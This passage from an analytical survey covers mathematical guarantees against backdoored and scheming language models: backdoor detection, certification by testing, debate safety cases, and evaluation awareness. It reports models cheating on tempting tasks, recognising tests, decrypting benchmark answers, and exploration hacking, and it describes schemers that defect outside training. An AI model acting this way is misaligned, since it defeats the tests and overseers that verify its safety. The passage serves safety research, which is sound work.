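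An attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who convey their secret rule for recognizing triggers to the model only through the labels of training examples. For the attack to work, the model must learn that rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could then run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

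Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on the number in a single position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. A second rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. On this rule, both sides stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples.

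The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger. When the trigger combined several text strings, an existing search method usually found good enough examples if there were up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each request looks random, so a particular bad input rarely comes up, and a majority vote over several choices of u is almost always right. The method extends to several learning tasks, but it requires a way to reconstruct the answer from the results of random queries, and there is no obvious way to do this for open-ended text.

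### What is left for large networks

A network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of at least roughly a billion. For 95% confidence, the voting theorem requires ε, the trigger's frequency, to be below about one in 300 billion. A system that handles a billion requests a day would receive a trigger that rare only about once a year. If the trigger appears in one input in a billion, there are distributions and original models for which no defender can do better than guessing.

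*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, responds that VC bounds for neural networks are "notoriously weak". The voting strategy uses learning, so it should benefit when learning works better than theory predicts. The proof supports this, since it uses the VC dimension only to bound the learner's error rate. If new models trained on a million examples reproduced the original's answers with 1% error, then by the same argument the strategy would catch random triggers rarer than one in five million, with a failure rate of about 3%. That error rate would be hard to achieve with language models, because retrained copies would probably disagree on many difficult questions and cause false alarms. The efficient version of the strategy also needs more than 900 votes for 99% confidence, each from a newly trained model.

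Christiano and colleagues also analyse a second strategy, which comes closer to the compression bounds. Before the game, the defender fixes a prior probability P(h) for every model h in the class. On receiving a suspect model, the defender draws one model at random, giving each h a weight of

P(h) · exp(−m × share of inputs on which h and the suspect disagree)

where m controls how closely the draw must match the suspect. The defender raises the alarm if the two models give different answers to the suspicious input. For a class of VC dimension d and a suitable prior, this works almost as well as voting.

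Their inequalities also give a bound in terms of description length. If K = −ln P(f) is the original model's description length in nats, the failure rate is at most exp(2mε)·K/m. The best m makes this about 5.4εK. For a network with a billion parameters and a description of one bit per parameter, 95% confidence requires ε below about one in 75 billion. That is only four times better than the VC version, because a billion-bit description is still very long.

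Drawing a model exactly in this way is also infeasible for a large network. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding random variation to the suspect model's weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did for their bounds. Kaneko calls the VC-based bound loose for current language models and instead compares how many examples the attacker and defender need. No known bound based on compression or implicit bias extends the guarantee to triggers common enough to matter in a large network.

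### How closely a schemer resembles a backdoored model

ARC studies backdoors partly because a scheming model resembles a backdoored one. The original model in the game corresponds to a reliably cooperative model, the backdoored model to a schemer, the trigger to an input that leads the schemer to stop cooperating, and the attacker to ordinary training.

On this analogy, the case for the rarity condition depends on the amount of training data growing in line with the number of parameters. ARC reasons that if a schemer's misbehaviour were common compared with 1/d, it would show up often during training, and training would remove it. If a billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion examples, a one-in-a-billion trigger would appear about 20 times. But developers often shape a model's behaviour with far smaller data sets. A trigger that appears in one input in a million would probably be absent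 from 100,000 examples, although it is a thousand times too common to meet the condition.

The larger problem is the assumption that the trigger is random. A schemer's trigger is not random, because it decides when to stop cooperating by reasoning about its situation, for instance about whether it is still in training. The trigger may also lie outside the training distribution, such as a date after training ends. The voting argument then gives no guarantee, because it relies on the new models' average error within that distribution.

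Retraining may also recreate the problem. In the game, the new models recover the output the original would have given. With a schemer, there may never have been a cooperative original, and whatever led training to produce a schemer could affect the new models too. If they all stop cooperating on the same input, the vote won't detect it. ARC also worries that other methods that favour "normal" models might favour scheming. It concludes that the voting strategy seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy.

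Kaneko's result doesn't easily apply to schemers either. It concerns rules learned from labelled training examples, whereas a schemer's training data need not contain any examples of the bad behaviour. Before the first failure, a defender would have no labelled examples to learn from.

ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences. A scheming model must detect that training is over, and a defender might notice that the part of the network that does this is active on the trigger but inactive on ordinary inputs. So far there are few examples of such defences beyond decision trees. Thomas Read found a logical formula that shows one difficulty. The formula has a backdoor on a single input, but for each of its components, every possible combination of incoming signals occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so a defender who checked one component at a time for unusual activity would find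 nothing.

Unlike the defender in the game, developers can also observe the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, the attacker's secret key would make the backdoor easy to detect, and ARC suggests that a record of training might do the same for a schemer. It proposes one version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, and another in which the attacker chooses the trigger, subject to a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

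## Certifying alignment from a finite number of tests

A developer who cannot rule out a hidden trigger by examining a network can still run the finished system many times and count its failures. Like any test on held-out data, this gives a valid estimate of the failure rate whatever the network's capacity. But confirming that failures are very rare takes very many tests.

### What a clean record proves

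Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester runs it on n inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were above 3/n, this chance would be below e^(−3), or about 5%. So if the tester sees no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and three million support a claim of at most one in a million. Hoeffding's bound would require about 1.5 trillion trials for one in a million, because it must also hold for error rates near one half, where results vary most. A single failure among the three million trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. If the graders notice only half of all failures, they need six million clean trials to support the one-in-a-million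 claim.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a system that handles a billion requests a day could fail a thousand times daily. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, or three days of that system's traffic.

### Drawing requirements at random

Developers want many different things from a system, so a single failure rate is a crude summary. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes Aligned-PAC learning, which treats the requirements as a random sample. Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of situations, and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. A probability distribution over requirements represents what the developers want, and the aim is a model that is unlikely to violate a requirement drawn at random from that distribution.

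The main example for Aligned-PAC learning is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. If the car is judged by its average performance, slightly better imitation on ordinary roads can outweigh a much worse response to hazards, because hazards are rare. Aligned-PAC learning makes avoiding hazards a separate requirement with its own distribution of hazardous situations, so their rarity on real roads doesn't matter. Once the car imitates humans well enough, further improvement cannot offset a failure to avoid hazards. This improves on a single average, at least for the dangers that developers think to include.

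To validate a model, a tester first fixes it, then draws fresh requirements and fresh examples of each. The guarantee holds for any hypothesis class, however large. In the simplest version, the tester accepts the model only if its average loss on every sampled requirement is within the threshold. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the tester wants confidence 1 − δ that the model exceeds the threshold by more than γ on at most a share ε of all requirements. The numbers needed, rounded up, are

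requirements: 2 ln(1/δ)/ε

examples of each: ln 2/(2γ²)

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this comes to 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, 35 examples have at least an even chance of exposing a violation larger than 0.1. If more than 1% of requirements had such violations, each sampled requirement would have at least a 0.5% chance of exposing one, and the chance that all 600 pass would be at most 5%. Only 300 requirements would be needed under the 3/n rule, but that rule assumes the tester detects every violation.

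Good models can easily fail this test. With a threshold of 20%, a model with a 10% error rate on every requirement would fail about 12 of the 600 by chance. A margin of 0.1 is also far too wide for serious harms. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 347,000 examples per requirement, or 208 million in total. Requirements that permit no failures need far fewer examples, because a single failure reveals a violation. About 700 for each would be enough.

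Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between a model's average squared violation on all requirements and on those used in training. The obvious method needs on the order of 1/ε³ examples for an accuracy of ε, because small samples make borderline requirements look violated when they aren't. They reduce this to 1/ε² by checking most requirements with very few examples and using larger samples for a few others to correct the bias. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

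### Meeting the requirements in training

The same paper adapts boosting for training. Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, tests it on fresh examples, and raises the weights of the requirements with the largest violations. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time someone uses it.

The theorem assumes that a single model could satisfy every requirement with room to spare, and that training always comes close to the best possible result, however the requirements are weighted. Suppose there are 100 requirements and each round trains a model whose weighted average loss is at least 0.05 below the thresholds. The theorem then guarantees success with 95% confidence after about 97,000 rounds. The guarantee applies to the average over all these models, so a few could behave badly.

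The larger gap is that meeting the training requirements doesn't ensure that the model meets others. For Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the principal open question is how many requirements a learner must see before its success extends to unseen ones. A union bound gives an answer for finite classes. But they note that the available complexity measures are often too loose to explain how neural networks generalize even in ordinary learning, so the same capacity problem arises in generalizing to new requirements.

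Validation on fresh requirements avoids that problem, but someone still has to construct the distribution they come from. A large collection may consist mostly of near-duplicates. An AI agent could propose requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the model under test. A certificate that covers 99% of requirements does not identify the 1% that the model may violate, which could include the one against sabotage.

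### Using the same tests again

All these guarantees hold only if developers fix the model before drawing the tests. In practice, developers test a model, change it and test it again on the same examples. If they choose among N models fixed in advance, the union bound raises the limit from 3/n to (3 + ln N)/n. With 1,000 candidates, bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 9.9 million clean trials, only 3.3 times the three million needed for a single model. But when each new model depends on earlier results, N must count every model that might have arisen, not just those the developers tried.

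This could be a huge number, yet researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea that successful strategies have short descriptions. An AI agent developed models for eight tasks, from image classification to language modelling, guided by scores on validation data. Another agent compressed each improved strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data alone. In 38 of 41 cases, it matched or beat the original, or fell no more than 5% short. A prompt that short can carry very little information about individual validation examples, which suggests that the gains were mostly real.

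They also restricted the first agent's feedback from the validation data to whether each new model beat the best so far. Over 50 attempts, the first seven improvements can occur in about 14 million different arrangements, counting the first attempt as an improvement. A union bound over these arrangements gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples, compared with 2.4 points for the first model. The agents did about as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores.

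The explanation makes the testable prediction that fresh agents given short prompts will fail to reproduce scores inflated by overfitting. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the score exceeded performance on untouched data by more than 10% in 38 of 102 cases. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts reproduced none of those 38 scores, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64.

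These results are reassuring when developers use a safety test to choose among a few broad approaches. They are much less reassuring when developers train a model on the cases it failed, because it may then pass by learning those cases. The bounds also assume that no information about the tests has leaked into the model's pretraining data, but such leaks can happen.

### Debate, with training that continues in use

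A developer could keep training a model during deployment instead of certifying a fixed one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, develops this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's safety case concerns an AI agent that runs in a data centre with no outside connection and does AI research for a company. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

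The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a human or a simulation of one judges the argument, and the systems receive rewards accordingly. The safety case depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
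3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The main gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out. The second claim requires judges without large systematic errors. It also requires a form of debate that a dishonest system can't win by making an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind.

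The third claim deals with distribution shift. The developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action in deployment, and retrain the agent every k steps. Online learning theory can then bound the regret, which is the total value lost compared with an aligned system. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and ε′ is the error rate left by debate training. The loss from adapting to new inputs, ρk√T, shrinks per decision as T grows. With k = 100, it averages 0.1ρ over a million decisions and 0.01ρ over 100 million, ignoring the constant factor. The loss per decision from the remaining errors does not shrink. At an error rate of 0.1%, the total reaches 1,000ρ over a million decisions.

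A bound that allows a thousand bad decisions may be acceptable if each one wastes an afternoon of computing time, but it is useless if a single one could cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes settings and say that the third and fourth claims both fail elsewhere.

Even in a low-stakes setting, the fourth claim depends on how errors are spread. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run between resets of the data centre, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run would be about one in four million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the thousandth would have the same average error rate. Retraining might interrupt the bad run if the debates caught the bad actions. Buhl and colleagues use the resets to limit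 coordination between runs, but acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

### An argument that alignment is unpredictable

Online learning has its own measure of capacity, the Littlestone dimension. For yes-or-no predictions, it is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes on the worst possible sequence, when the learner sees the right answer after each prediction and some model in the class is always right. It can be much larger than the VC dimension. For example, a class of a million cut-offs on the whole numbers has a VC dimension of 1 but a Littlestone dimension of 19. An adversary can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and declare every guess wrong. Each mistake roughly halves the number of possible cut-offs, so the learner makes 19 mistakes before only one is left.

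Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, treat a language model's safe responses as a hypothesis class, whose Littlestone dimension determines how many mistakes the model may make when someone asks for something harmful. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein had proved that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky infer that nobody without full access to the safe responses can efficiently predict how often alignment will fail. They see a benefit in this because attackers could not predict failures either.

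The inference is weak because the hardness result concerns the worst case over all classes, and the class of one model's safe responses might be an easy case. The Littlestone dimension also describes an ideal learner that, unlike a deployed model, receives the right answer after every prediction. Testers want to know how often an actual model fails, which they can estimate by sampling without knowing the dimension. Attackers don't need to know it either, since they can use trial and error to find prompts that defeat safety training.

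The supporting experiments consist of a few single prompts. Spelda and Stritecky set the mistake bound at 13 for a reference answer 13 tokens long, but the length of an answer does not determine the Littlestone dimension. A class that contains only one response has dimension 0, and a dimension of 13 requires at least 8,192 different responses. The argument may show that worst-case mistake bounds are impractical for language models, but it doesn't show that the models' failure rates are unpredictable.

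### Tests that resemble real use

More seriously, the 3/n rule covers only the distribution from which the tests are drawn. One remedy is to draw the tests from deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays recent user conversations, with identifying details removed, using an unreleased model. OpenAI uses this method to predict the rates of undesirable behaviour, including rare kinds, but notes that outside evaluators generally cannot do the same because the conversations are private.

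If a model handles a million replayed conversations without a failure, its failure rate on such conversations is below about three in a million. That bound does not extend to tasks that nobody has yet trusted a model to do. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks of this kind, so the task alone could give a model good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details.

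A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of three million tests. Only the other 300,000 are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the bound on its failure rate is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. Even this assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use. If the model recognises every test, the record provides no bound.

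### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. Developers have since released stronger models.

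These scores depend on the method. The choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, and all the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than others. The experiment also measures what models can do when asked directly, not whether they think about tests unprompted. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

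Developers often look for remarks in a model's output such as "this is probably a test". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model made such remarks about as often in most safety tests as in deployment, but warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that went further than remarks, recognising the benchmark during a test of finding information on the web and decrypting the answers.

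A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted performance substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

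*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models that found a large effect in the more worrying direction. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, but it is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's because the added sentence revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured.

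Anthropic audited the related model Claude Mythos 5.2, using interpretability tools to examine its internal states, and found that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

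Safety training can make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. The paper proposes narrowing safety claims when models may behave differently in tests and in deployment. This difference is hard to measure because, as *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues, checking any measure of test awareness requires data from deployment, where a failure could do harm.

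### Estimating rare failures without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to work out failure rates from a network's structure, without the many trials that random sampling needs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Seeing one by random sampling would take about 10^18 trials, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

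The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. Suppose a hidden trigger, present in one input in a billion, makes all three hold at once. Each condition's own probability rises by only 0.1%, which three million samples would almost certainly not reveal, but a catastrophe is a billion times as likely as estimated. The method therefore needs an explanation of the network detailed enough to include the trigger.

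ARC does not expect humans to understand such explanations. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network, that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling with the same computation. The algorithm must deduce the estimate from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples. ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have more structure to exploit. It also conjectures that another algorithm could build the explanation alongside training, using a similar amount of computation to the training.

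So far, ARC has results only for settings that are far from a language model. It has an algorithm that is competitive with sampling for certain random geometric problems, experimental support and a proof sketch for wide networks with random weights, and partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

An estimate deduced from the weights would not require running the model on tests that it might recognise. But the estimate would still apply only to a chosen distribution of inputs, and any errors in the detector used to classify outputs as catastrophic would carry over to it. ARC proposes to search for distributions that make catastrophes more likely and to train the model against them. This search would be far too slow if each estimate required billions of samples.
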